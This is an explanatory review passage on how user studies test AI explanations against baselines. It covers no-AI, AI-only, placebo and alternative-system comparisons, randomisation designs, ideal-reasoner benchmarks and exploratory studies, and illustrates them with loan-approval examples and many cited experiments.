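# Testing AI Explanations Against Baselines: User Studies With and Without the Explanation

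## Explanation systems and what they can be compared with

An explanation system is an AI system that gives an output along with information meant to show people why it gave that output. Researchers call the field explainable AI, or XAI. For example, a bank's program takes in details of a loan application, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and recommends that the loan officer reject it. Next to the recommendation is a bar chart, with a long bar for the missing credit history and a short bar in the opposite direction for the applicant's income. The officer looks at all this and decides whether to approve the loan.

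The bar chart is the explanation component, the part an engineer can remove without changing the program's output, which here is a recommendation to reject and a confidence level. So whether the chart helps the officer is a separate question from whether the program does.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, on a public dataset of 614 loan requests with eleven features each. They then asked 288 people recruited online to accept or reject eight requests. The model was right about 83% of the time on its test data, but Cau and Spano chose eight requests of which it got only five right, to see whether people would follow it when it was wrong.

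### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output, as the bar chart does. The two standard methods are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted formula that approximates the model near the original input. The formula's weights are the explanation. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published a year later, uses the Shapley value from game theory. For each feature, it takes every combination of the other features, measures how much the prediction changes when the feature is added, and computes a weighted average of those changes. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a base value.

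An explanation by similar examples shows past cases that resemble the current one. Cau and Spano showed the three nearest applications from the training data, with the model's prediction for each.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and is denied a loan, but would have got it if they earned £45,000.

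Language models have added the written rationale, an explanation in ordinary prose. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several forms of it: the reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces before its answer; a summary of that trace, which is roughly what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users; and an argument for the answer that the model writes afterwards. These rationales are easy to read but may not describe the computation that led to the answer, whereas a LIME weight is derived from the model's behaviour near the case being explained. Producing the reasoning trace may also be part of how the model reaches its answer. Researchers can still compare results with and without the trace, because hiding it from the reader doesn't change the answer.

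### What an explanation may improve

People who add a chart to a lending program may want any of four things from it.

They may want the officer to understand how the model behaves. One test is to show her a new application and ask what the model will recommend. *CoAX* (2026) measured understanding this way and included a group that never saw an explanation.

Or they may want her to trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. An officer can rely on the program without trusting it, for example if she dislikes it but follows it because her manager insists. Over-reliance means following the program when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. An officer who avoids both shows appropriate reliance.

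The remaining aim is better decisions, measured here by the share of applications the officer judges correctly. The most ambitious version of this aim is complementary performance, where the officer and the program together do better than either would alone.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, add to the list the purposes of developers who want to repair a model, learners who want to gain knowledge from it, and applicants who want a different answer next time. For a rejected applicant, they score an explanation by multiplying two quantities, whether she follows the advice and how much she gains if she does. Advice to earn £15,000 more may be accurate but score close to zero because she probably can't follow it.

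These aims can conflict. In Cau and Spano's test, the program makes three mistakes on eight applications. Without the chart, an officer might follow the program on seven and overrule one of its mistakes, getting six right. A chart that made every recommendation look well founded could lead her to follow all eight and get only five right. Her trust and reliance would have increased, and she might even understand the program better, since she could now predict what it would recommend.

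*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants saw the model's internal weights and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the weights of a model with two features were the best at predicting its output. Yet in most of the experiments, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Too much information seems to have been the cause, because the difference nearly disappeared when a line of text pointed out the unusual apartments.

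Cau and Spano found at most a hint of the opposite pattern. Their participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, but accuracy tended to be higher with counterfactuals. This trend (p = .015) missed the researchers' own significance threshold of .01.

### The possible baselines

Kenny and colleagues point out that an explanation's score is meaningful only when compared with the score of an alternative. The choice of alternative determines what researchers can learn from the study.

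| Baseline | What the loan officer sees | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided condition | The application | Do the recommendation and the explanation together help? |
| AI-only condition | The application and the recommendation, sometimes with its confidence | Does the explanation add anything to the recommendation? |
| Placebo explanation | The recommendation, with a text or display that looks like an explanation but carries no useful information | Does the content of the explanation matter, or only its presence? |
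| Another system | A different explanation, or a different aid | Is this explanation better than what the bank could use instead? |

When a study compares people given an AI recommendation and its explanation with people working unaided, any gain combines the effect of the recommendation with the effect of adding the explanation. Even a large gain therefore cannot show that the explanation helped, because the explanation may have had no effect or made performance worse.

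In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people hard visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing, with 20 people in each of five conditions. People with no AI help solved 24.6%. The four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no statistically significant differences among them. These included people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation and people who saw the answer alone. With groups of 20, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the explanation. Still, a researcher who had run only the unaided group and an explanation group would have reported a gain of some 30 points and very probably credited the explanation instead of the answer. The trend for counterfactuals in Cau and Spano's loan study has the same weakness, because their baseline was the condition with no AI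 and they found no differences in accuracy among the conditions with AI.

The AI-only condition removes this problem. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it. The difference can be large. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 80 people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who saw the AI's answer with a rationale from a language model got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw the answer alone. The AI was right on 60% of the questions in both conditions, so the improvement can be attributed to the rationale.

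Researchers can also test the same person under each condition in turn. Participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which uses a loan task much like Cau and Spano's, first decide alone and then again with the system's help. In a study of 27 people with the same type of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues also separated the AI's answer from its explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after the answer appeared and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale of one to five, barely changed when the answer appeared and then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation. This design needs fewer people, but deciding alone first may change how they use the help. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for an estimate before showing the model, people who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments.

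If the full system and the AI-only condition produce different results, people may be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation will satisfy users more than none, and that a placebo is therefore the fairer baseline. In their chess study, the placebo for a recommended move was "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew because the program only recommended best moves. The informative version was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". As a placebo, a lending program could tell the officer that the application does not meet the criteria for approval. For feature attribution, the placebo can be a display with random contents. One of the studies that *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-analysed included heatmaps that highlighted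 words at random.

A bank that has already decided to show explanations still has to choose which kind. It might compare the bar chart with a chat assistant, a plain confidence score, or reasons written by an expert. Cohen and colleagues included expert rationales in the LSAT experiment, and people who saw them got 55.5% right, well below the group that saw the language model's rationales. Such a comparison ranks the options. Kenny and colleagues describe a study in which 70 healthcare professionals used one of three explanation dashboards to improve a model's training data. The dashboard that combined two kinds of explanation produced the best results, but every participant had a dashboard, so the study doesn't show how the professionals would have done without one.

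### Levels of evaluation and types of study

Studies with the same baseline can differ in who takes part and what they do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do real tasks, or part of a task if the whole takes too long. For example, loan officers decide on loan applications. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want it to use a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations from other people help with the same task.

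Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that members of the public can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what change to an application would get it approved. Cau and Spano's study has a task that looks realistic, but it is human-grounded in practice because its participants had almost no experience of approving loans.

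Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a proxy for explanation quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions, without involving human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly when experiments with people have already validated the type of model or the proxy, when a method is immature, or when a human study would be unethical. According to Kenny and colleagues, however, most evaluation relies on such proxies.

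Some recent studies use language models in place of participants. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without a prose version of the SHAP values. The prose did not raise the judges' accuracy on any of five tasks. Kenny and colleagues tested whether models can stand in for people by checking whether 14 models ranked explanations in the same order as the participants of five earlier studies. Agreement was generally positive but uneven. On the dashboard study, only five of the 14 models showed agreement with people that held up under resampling. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the method to complement user studies, not to replace them.

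Studies with people also differ in purpose. Researchers run an exploratory study to learn what people do with a system and why, without testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. They might sit beside a few loan officers, ask them to think aloud while they decide, and interview them afterwards about the parts of the screen they used or ignored.

A controlled evaluation assigns people to conditions, usually at random, to measure the effect of one difference between the conditions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed everyone who worked with a model the same apartments and predictions and varied only the model's presentation, so they could attribute any difference in behaviour to the presentation.

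## What removing the explanation measures, in theory

When a loan officer decides an application with a bar chart on her screen explaining the model's output, the chart's effect on that decision is the difference between her result, right or wrong, and the result she would have had without the chart. Nobody can observe both results, because once she has decided she can't come to the application fresh. Researchers therefore estimate the average effect, which is the expected outcome for people who see the input, the output and the explanation, minus the expected outcome for people who see only the input and the output. The outcome may be accuracy, money lost on bad loans, or a score on a trust questionnaire.

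Random assignment justifies the subtraction. If officers could choose whether to see the chart, those who chose it might be the more careful ones, who would have decided better anyway. When a coin toss decides who sees the chart, the two groups differ on average only in the chart, so the group without it shows how the other group would have done without it. Chance can still put the better officers in one group, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty.

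*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) lists three requirements for such a comparison when an AI recommendation is assigned. The assignment must be independent of how the cases would have turned out, every case must have some chance of being in either condition, and any effect of the recommendation on the outcome must come through the human's decision. In the bank, an explanation would violate the last requirement if the officer passed the chart on to applicants and some of them then managed their money differently.

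### A worked example

Suppose a lending program is right on 80 of 100 applications, and officers working unaided get 70 right. The bank gives one group of officers only the program's recommendation and another group the recommendation with a bar chart.

| | Unaided | Recommendation only | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on the 80 cases the program gets right | | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
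| Correct decisions on the 20 cases the program gets wrong | | 10 (50%) | 6 (30%) |
| Correct decisions in total | 70 | 82 | 82 |

A study that compared the full system with unaided officers would report a gain of 12 points. All 12 points come from the recommendation, not the chart.

The chart made the officers follow the program more often. Each decision is a yes or a no, so an officer who is wrong when the program is wrong has followed it. With the chart, officers followed the program 95% of the time when it was right, up from 90%, and 70% of the time when it was wrong, up from 50%. So they also became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

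Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems. For the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, they calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she had to side with the AI as often as the real person did. Her drop in performance under that restriction is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The rest of the real person's shortfall comes from following it on the wrong cases.

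The effect of the chart also depends on how good the program is. Let p be the program's accuracy. The chart gains 5 points on the share p of cases that the program gets right and loses 20 points on the remaining share, so its effect is

0.05p − 0.20(1 − p) = 0.25p − 0.20

This is zero at p = 0.8, as in the table. At p = 0.6 the chart lowers accuracy by 5 points, and at p = 0.9 it raises accuracy by 2.5 points, though it influences people equally in all three cases.

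For this reason, the choice of test cases can determine whether an explanation appears to help or hurt. In Cau and Spano's study, the loan model did worse on the eight requests that participants saw than on its test data. With the invented rates above, adding a chart would produce a loss of 4.4 points at the model's accuracy on those eight requests and a gain of a little under one point at its accuracy on the test data. Holding the two rates fixed in the formula is a simplification. People who keep running into errors may stop following the model's advice, with or without a chart, so researchers can't assume that rates measured with one program apply to another.

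An accuracy gain can also come from persuasion alone. If an explanation makes officers follow the program 10 percentage points more often, whether the program is right or wrong, their accuracy changes by 0.10p − 0.10(1 − p), where p is the share of cases the program gets right. The change is positive whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.8, accuracy rises by 6 points, although the officers have learned nothing about when to trust the program. To detect this, researchers need to measure how often officers follow the program when it is right and when it is wrong, as well as the total change in accuracy.

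### Assigning people or assigning cases

The bank can randomise by officer, so that each officer sees the chart on all of her cases or none, or by application, so that every officer sees the chart on a random half of her cases.

Randomising applications lets each officer serve as her own comparison, so differences in skill between officers matter less and a study can use very few people. Imai and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases decided by a single judge, who saw a risk score for some defendants and not for others.

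The drawback is that this design assumes what the officer saw on earlier cases doesn't affect her decisions on later ones. That assumption is a poor fit for explanations, since people are supposed to learn from them. An officer who notices from the charts that the program ignores guarantors will remember this on cases without a chart. Her decisions on those cases improve, the gap between her two sets of decisions narrows, and the study may find no effect even though the explanation taught her a great deal.

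Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define several effects of algorithmic advice as a whole, and their definitions also apply to an explanation. The immediate effect is the chart's effect the first time an officer sees it. The habituation effect is the difference, on the same later case, between an officer who has seen the chart every time and one who is seeing it for the first time. The global effect is the sum of these two, and it compares officers who always have the chart with officers who never do. A bank deciding whether to install the chart for everyone needs to know the global effect. The skilling effect compares officers who have just lost the chart with officers who never had it. A positive skilling effect means officers learned something lasting from the chart, and a negative one means they have come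 to depend on it.

A study that randomises applications can miss much of the global effect. Suppose the chart makes officers agree with the program 10 points more often at first, and months of seeing it on every case add another 20 points. Suppose also that this habit grows with the share of recent cases that had a chart, which is how Wang and Baiocchi model a growing tendency to defer to the machine. Officers who see the chart on half their cases then acquire half the habit, worth 10 points, so the study measures a total rise of 20 points. If the bank installed the chart everywhere, the rise would eventually reach 30 points.

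Whether this matters in practice is harder to establish. Imai and colleagues tested whether the share of cases with a risk score on one hearing date influenced the judge's decisions on the next, and found no statistically significant effect. They didn't know the order of cases within a day. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that such a test is unlikely to detect the problem because it reshuffles which cases get a score without changing the overall share that do. If the judge's responsiveness depends on that overall share, it will have settled at one level for nearly all the cases, and reshuffling them won't reveal the dependence.

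Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that measures all four effects. Some people always have the assistance, some never do, some gain it at staggered dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered dates. This design needs more participants, because at any moment only some of them contribute to the estimate of the global effect. Researchers who want only that effect are better off splitting people into "always" and "never" groups. In Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 took changes in behaviour over repeated use into account.

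For an explanation that people will use every day, randomising people is usually safer, but it works less well if officers in the two groups sit next to each other and talk about the charts.

### One condition per person or both

In a between-subjects study, each person is in one condition, while in a within-subjects study, everyone goes through both, often in two blocks. A within-subjects study can use fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, but the first block may influence the second.

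*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), for example, tested the effect of adding a text to displays that explain a model, such as SHAP plots and heatmaps. 128 people saw seven displays, once on their own and once with a text in which the language model GPT-5.6 Sol explained what they meant. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.46 points if they had seen the bare displays first, but by only 0.25 if they had seen the text first.

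The likely reason is that people in the second group had already read an explanation of the displays they later rated without one, and presumably remembered some of it. But practice would produce the same pattern. If ratings rise in the second block, the gap widens when the explanation comes second and narrows when it comes first.

Truss and colleagues gave half the participants each order, which is called counterbalancing. Averaging over the two orders cancels the effect of practice. It also cancels carry-over if the carry-over is equally strong in both directions, an assumption that *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) states formally. There is good reason to doubt this assumption for explanations, because seeing an explanation gives people much more to remember than not seeing one. Suppose a chart raises accuracy by 6 points, and 4 of those points persist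 after it is removed. Officers who start without the chart gain 6 points when they get it, while those who start with it lose only 2 when it is removed. The average is 4 points, a third below the true effect.

One check for carryover is to compare only the first blocks, as if the study had been between-subjects. For Truss and colleagues, this gave a gain of 0.349 points, compared with 0.352 for the full data, so any carryover doesn't seem to have distorted their average. The check loses the precision that the within-subject design was chosen for. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) argues against automatically pooling both blocks or automatically going back to one condition per person.

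### An ideal reasoner as the yardstick

Even a well-measured effect of zero could mean that the chart is bad, or that the officers were already deciding as well as anyone could with the information on the screen. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, contains a method for telling these cases apart.

They start by describing the task as a decision problem with a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world, the probability of each state before any evidence comes in, and a score for each action in each state. The score doesn't have to be accuracy. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and no biopsy scores something in between.

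Next they imagine an ideal reasoner who knows the joint distribution of the evidence and the true state, meaning how often each combination of application details, recommendation and explanation occurs with a loan that the applicant repays. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected score. Her average score is the rational benchmark, which nobody with the same evidence can beat on average.

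The invented example can illustrate the three quantities that follow. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants would repay, and the ideal reasoner, given the applications, would decide 90 correctly.

- The theoretic value of explanation is the benchmark minus the best score available without looking at the individual case. Someone who knew only that 60 in 100 repay would approve everyone and be right 60 times, so the value is 30 points. It depends on the task alone and is the same for every explanation.
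- The human-complementary value is the part of the benchmark that people's decisions don't already capture. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the ideal reasoner nothing but the decisions that people made without the explanation, and see how well she can do. If she can't improve on the officers' 82, there are 8 points left to gain.
- The behavioural value is the causal effect from the start of this section, which here is zero.

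In this case the chart failed, because it added none of the 8 available points. If the benchmark had been 83 instead of 90, we could conclude very little about the chart from the same result, since even a perfect chart could have added only one point.

Both verdicts depend on estimating the benchmark, which is difficult when the input is a text or an image. If every review in a dataset is unique, a reasoner who has memorised the dataset looks infallible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore group similar inputs into clusters and check the result on held-out data. Clustering discards detail, so it may understate how much room a task leaves for improvement. People may also know things that the model doesn't, for example when an officer has met the applicant. In that case the researchers add people's decisions to the evidence before computing the benchmark.

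### Why an explanation can't help the ideal reasoner

According to Guo, Ustun and Hullman's Proposition 1, an explanation computed only from the input and the output does not raise the ideal reasoner's expected score if she already has both.

The explanation can't lower her score, because she is free to ignore it, and it can't raise her score, because she could have worked it out herself. Once she knows the application and the recommendation, she knows which chart will appear, so seeing it doesn't change her estimate of the chance of repayment. In information economics, the explanation is called a garbling of what she already has, meaning a version of a signal that has been processed further, possibly with noise added. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), summarizing David Blackwell's theory, explains that a garbling can't increase the expected score in any decision problem.

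Any benefit to real people must then come from compensating for their limits. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds. Some people perceive the evidence imperfectly. An officer skimming eleven fields might overlook the missing credit history, then notice it because of the long bar on the chart. Others understand the evidence but choose erratically. An explanation can help them check the recommendation. If the chart gives most weight to something the officer knows is irrelevant, she has a reason to overrule the program. The LSAT questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment contained everything a perfect logician would need to answer them, but people still did much better with a language model's rationale.

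Because of the same limits, explanations can also do harm. The ideal reasoner can always ignore useless information, but a real officer may find a neat chart persuasive, as in the worked example.

How much the proposition rules out depends on its assumptions, the strongest of which is that the reasoner knows the joint distribution. Under this assumption, a corollary in the paper shows that the model's prediction is also worthless to her if she can see everything the model sees. No real loan officer knows the joint distribution. A model's recommendation helps her because the model was trained on thousands of past loans and reflects patterns she has never had the chance to observe. The proposition is therefore no more an argument against explanations than against predictions.

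An explanation can also help someone who reasons perfectly and pays full attention, if she doesn't know enough about the model. Suppose an officer thinks it equally likely that the bank has installed a new program that is right 90% of the time or an old one that is right 60% of the time. Her own judgement is right 70% of the time. If she can't tell which program she has, she does best by always following it, and she can expect to be right 75% of the time. Now suppose that only the old program puts weight on postcodes, and that the chart shows this weight as a bar. She can then use her own judgement when she sees the bar and follow the program when she doesn't, which raises her expected accuracy to 80%.

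Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that a person who knows nothing about how the evidence or the predictions relate to the truth has no basis for judging an explanation. An explanation could help her only if it stated something directly about the outcome, such as the probability that the recommendation is correct. The usual explanations are for people who know something about the task but not everything.

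The other assumption is that the explanation contains no outside information. A chart may show inputs that are missing from the officer's screen, and a chat assistant may look up an applicant's employer and find that it closed last week. Either would give the ideal reasoner new information. Random variation in how a language model words its rationale would give her no information about the applicant.

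An explanation can contain general facts that an ideal reasoner would already know but participants may not. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, the text beside a heatmap of a circuit board mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. Participants presumably didn't know this, and the display without the text didn't include it. Some of the extra trust in that scenario may therefore have come from the good report about the tool rather than from a better understanding of the heatmap. Removing this kind of explanation removes both the information about the tool's performance and any help in understanding its output.

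### Failed explanations and tasks with little to gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their framework to two existing studies. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, with an AI's help and with or without several types of explanation. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The reanalysis found that for nearly every type of explanation, even an ideal reasoner who already had the decisions people made without the explanation would gain almost nothing from seeing it. The small changes in accuracy therefore aren't strong evidence that the explanations were badly designed. People can generally tell whether a reviewer liked a book, and highlighted words gave them little information they hadn't already used.

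In the second study, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value an ideal reasoner could get from the texts. Heatmaps of the words that influenced the model's predictions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that their method, if applied beforehand, would have predicted the disappointing result in the sentiment task. The contrast between the tasks supports them, but they made this prediction after seeing the results. It also relied on how much information the explanations carried, which is an imperfect guide to what people will do. In the hotel task, even heatmaps of random words raised accuracy by 7 points. The paper argues that an explanation can help by getting people to use information already in front of them, so one that carries little information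 may still have an effect. A safer use of the framework is to run a pilot without explanations, measure how much of the available information people leave unused, and avoid tasks where they leave almost none.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a prospective test in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that a model could use them but participants couldn't interpret them. They also built a new explanation, which took standard SHAP values and highlighted the features through which the prediction added the most information to people's own guesses.

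With the model that used the disguised features, seeing the prediction alone cut people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP values made no difference (5.88), but adding SHAP values with the highlights raised the reduction to 6.94. With a second model, which lacked the disguised features and so had less to add, the reduction with highlights was 5.31. An explanation aimed at the gap in people's knowledge helped more than one that described the model in general. However, the benefit was about one point, and the researchers had created the gap themselves.

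### What participants have to know

Researchers can compare people with an ideal reasoner only if they have given those people what the reasoner would need. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that in many studies of AI advice, researchers don't do this and then blame participants for the results.

They describe an imaginary experiment of a familiar type. Participants start with $10 and decide whether to book each of 20 flights. They lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or pass up one that is on time. Everyone sees the flight's details, a prediction from a model that is right 80% of the time, and a confidence figure. Half also see a LIME explanation. Those who see it follow wrong predictions more often, and the experimenters conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

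Participants could not have worked out the best decision, because nobody told them how often flights are late. The confidence figure doesn't make up for this, because it gives the chance that the model is correct for flights with those details, regardless of which way it predicted. Participants had to guess what was missing, and the researchers then marked them against information they had never received.

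Researchers can begin to ask where a participant went wrong once she has been given the right information. Hullman and colleagues list four possibilities: she may have started from the wrong base rate, misread the display, updated her beliefs incorrectly, or held sound beliefs and still picked the wrong action. To make this analysis possible, they want researchers to tell participants the options, the possible outcomes, how the scoring works, and either the base rate or a figure that already takes it into account. Researchers should also judge participants' decisions by the same rule that determines their pay. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. All 39 studies drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten had given participants enough information in even one condition.

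A related difficulty is that over-reliance is usually defined by how a decision turned out. If an officer using the program that is right on 80 of 100 applications cannot tell which 20 it gets wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then follow it on all 20 of its mistakes, which counts as complete over-reliance even though she has made no error of judgement.

The basic comparison is still valid. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show a causal effect on accuracy even if participants knew neither the base rate nor the scoring rule. The flight study could therefore report that the LIME display made people follow more wrong predictions, but not that people were wrong to follow them.

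## Exploratory studies of how people use explanation features

Researchers run exploratory studies to learn how people use an explanation, which an experiment can leave unclear even when it shows that the explanation changed their decisions. If a bar chart changed loan officers' decisions, for example, the officers may have read every bar, glanced at the longest one, or felt reassured that the chart was there without looking at it.

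In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they work. This reveals doubts and misreadings as they happen, though having to talk may make people more careful than usual. In an interview, people explain afterwards what they used and why, but their answers rely on memory. In a contextual inquiry, the researcher watches someone do realistic work and asks about it on the spot.

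An interaction log records clicks, times and mouse positions, including behaviour that people forget to mention, but not the reasons for it. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, logged where people kept the mouse while they checked a program's guesses about film genres. When people could ask the program to highlight the sentences behind a guess, the mouse was over the plot summary about 31% of the time, compared with 48% when they couldn't. Qu and colleagues suspect that people were busy clicking the highlighting buttons, though people may instead have read less of the plot.

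A design probe is a prototype built to see how people respond to it. In 2019, Hohman and colleagues built one called Gamut, an interactive display of a prediction model. Data scientists found it useful to have both local explanations, which cover a single output, and global ones, which cover the whole model. Radensky, Downey and colleagues reported in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2021) that novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones. A probe can reveal preferences that interviews about an imaginary tool would miss, but people are reacting to one particular design.

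### Data scientists and planted errors

Kaur, Nori and colleagues combined several of these methods in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) to find out whether data scientists use explanation tools as intended. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built six common problems from the interviews, such as badly filled-in missing values, into an exercise.

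The exercise used US census data from 1994 and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the people who earned more than that, Kaur and colleagues replaced the person's age with 38, the average for the whole dataset. The model learned to associate being 38 with higher income, so its predictions spiked at that age.

Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model in a contextual inquiry. Five used SHAP charts, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can inspect each one. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed something wrong with age. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same job category under three names.

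They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant admitted not knowing the reason for the spike at 38 but concluded that it "makes sense". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". By contrast, two participants made little use of the tool, one of them after failing to work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

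Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. They assigned each person at random to GAM or SHAP, and to genuine or manipulated charts. The manipulated charts had feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their ratings of its readiness for deployment did not differ significantly from those of people who saw genuine charts. Only 5.6% of people could accurately say what the score axis meant on a chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the other charts.

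Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust and misuse these tools. The planted errors provide firm evidence for part of that conclusion, because most people missed them. But everyone in both studies had a tool. Seven of the eleven missed the problem with age even though their chart showed it as a spike. Without the chart, all eleven might have missed it, or some might have plotted the raw data and spotted it at once.

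Rearranging the names lowered people's confidence in the model, and because the survey assigned people at random, this shows that the content of the charts mattered. People given GAM charts read them more accurately than people given SHAP charts, but this comparison is less conclusive because the two tools were explaining different models, as SHAP was too slow to run on a GAM.

### How long people look at an explanation

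In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) reported an exploratory study. They had originally planned to test hypotheses about trust, but realised from the data that they had wrongly assumed people would read the explanations.

Participants judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They saw a table of grades and background details, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Spillner and colleagues analysed data from 283 people in four groups: 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw highlighting in the table, 63 saw a bar chart and 74 read a text. All three explanations showed how much each feature had contributed to the suggestion.

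The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

People seem to have taken the task seriously, though this at first suggested otherwise. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, and people who decided quickly did no worse than the rest. The hidden instruction was also a poor test because it happened to be in the easiest task, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed, so nobody had much reason to read on. Some people may also have read the instruction and declined to give an answer they knew was wrong.

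The logs are consistent with people reading an explanation when they need it. Participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Highlighting roughly doubled the time compared with no explanation, the bar chart tripled it and the text quadrupled it, although text takes longer to read.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Switching was more common with text and bar chart explanations, mainly among people who had no experience with AI. In that group, people who read a text explanation switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. The text seems to have persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad.

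This result needs a follow-up experiment before anyone builds on it. Spillner and colleagues chose their analysis after seeing the data, and they describe the split between good and bad switches without modelling it. The groups also came from two different rounds of the study. The no-explanation and highlighting groups were in the first round, in which the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions. The text and bar chart groups were in the second, which used a real model held to the same accuracy. A difference between the text and no-explanation groups could therefore partly be a difference between the rounds.

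The finding about attention is more robust, and it affects how to interpret controlled evaluations. If an experiment finds that an explanation had no effect, the explanation may have been useless, or people may not have read it.

### One recommender, two studies

Radensky and colleagues examined the same explanations in an exploratory study and then in a controlled one. Their system, Semantic Sanity, recommends computer science papers. Its local explanation lists two to four terms that led it to recommend a particular paper. Its global explanation is a sidebar of the 80 terms that matter most to the whole feed, and users can raise or lower each term's influence.

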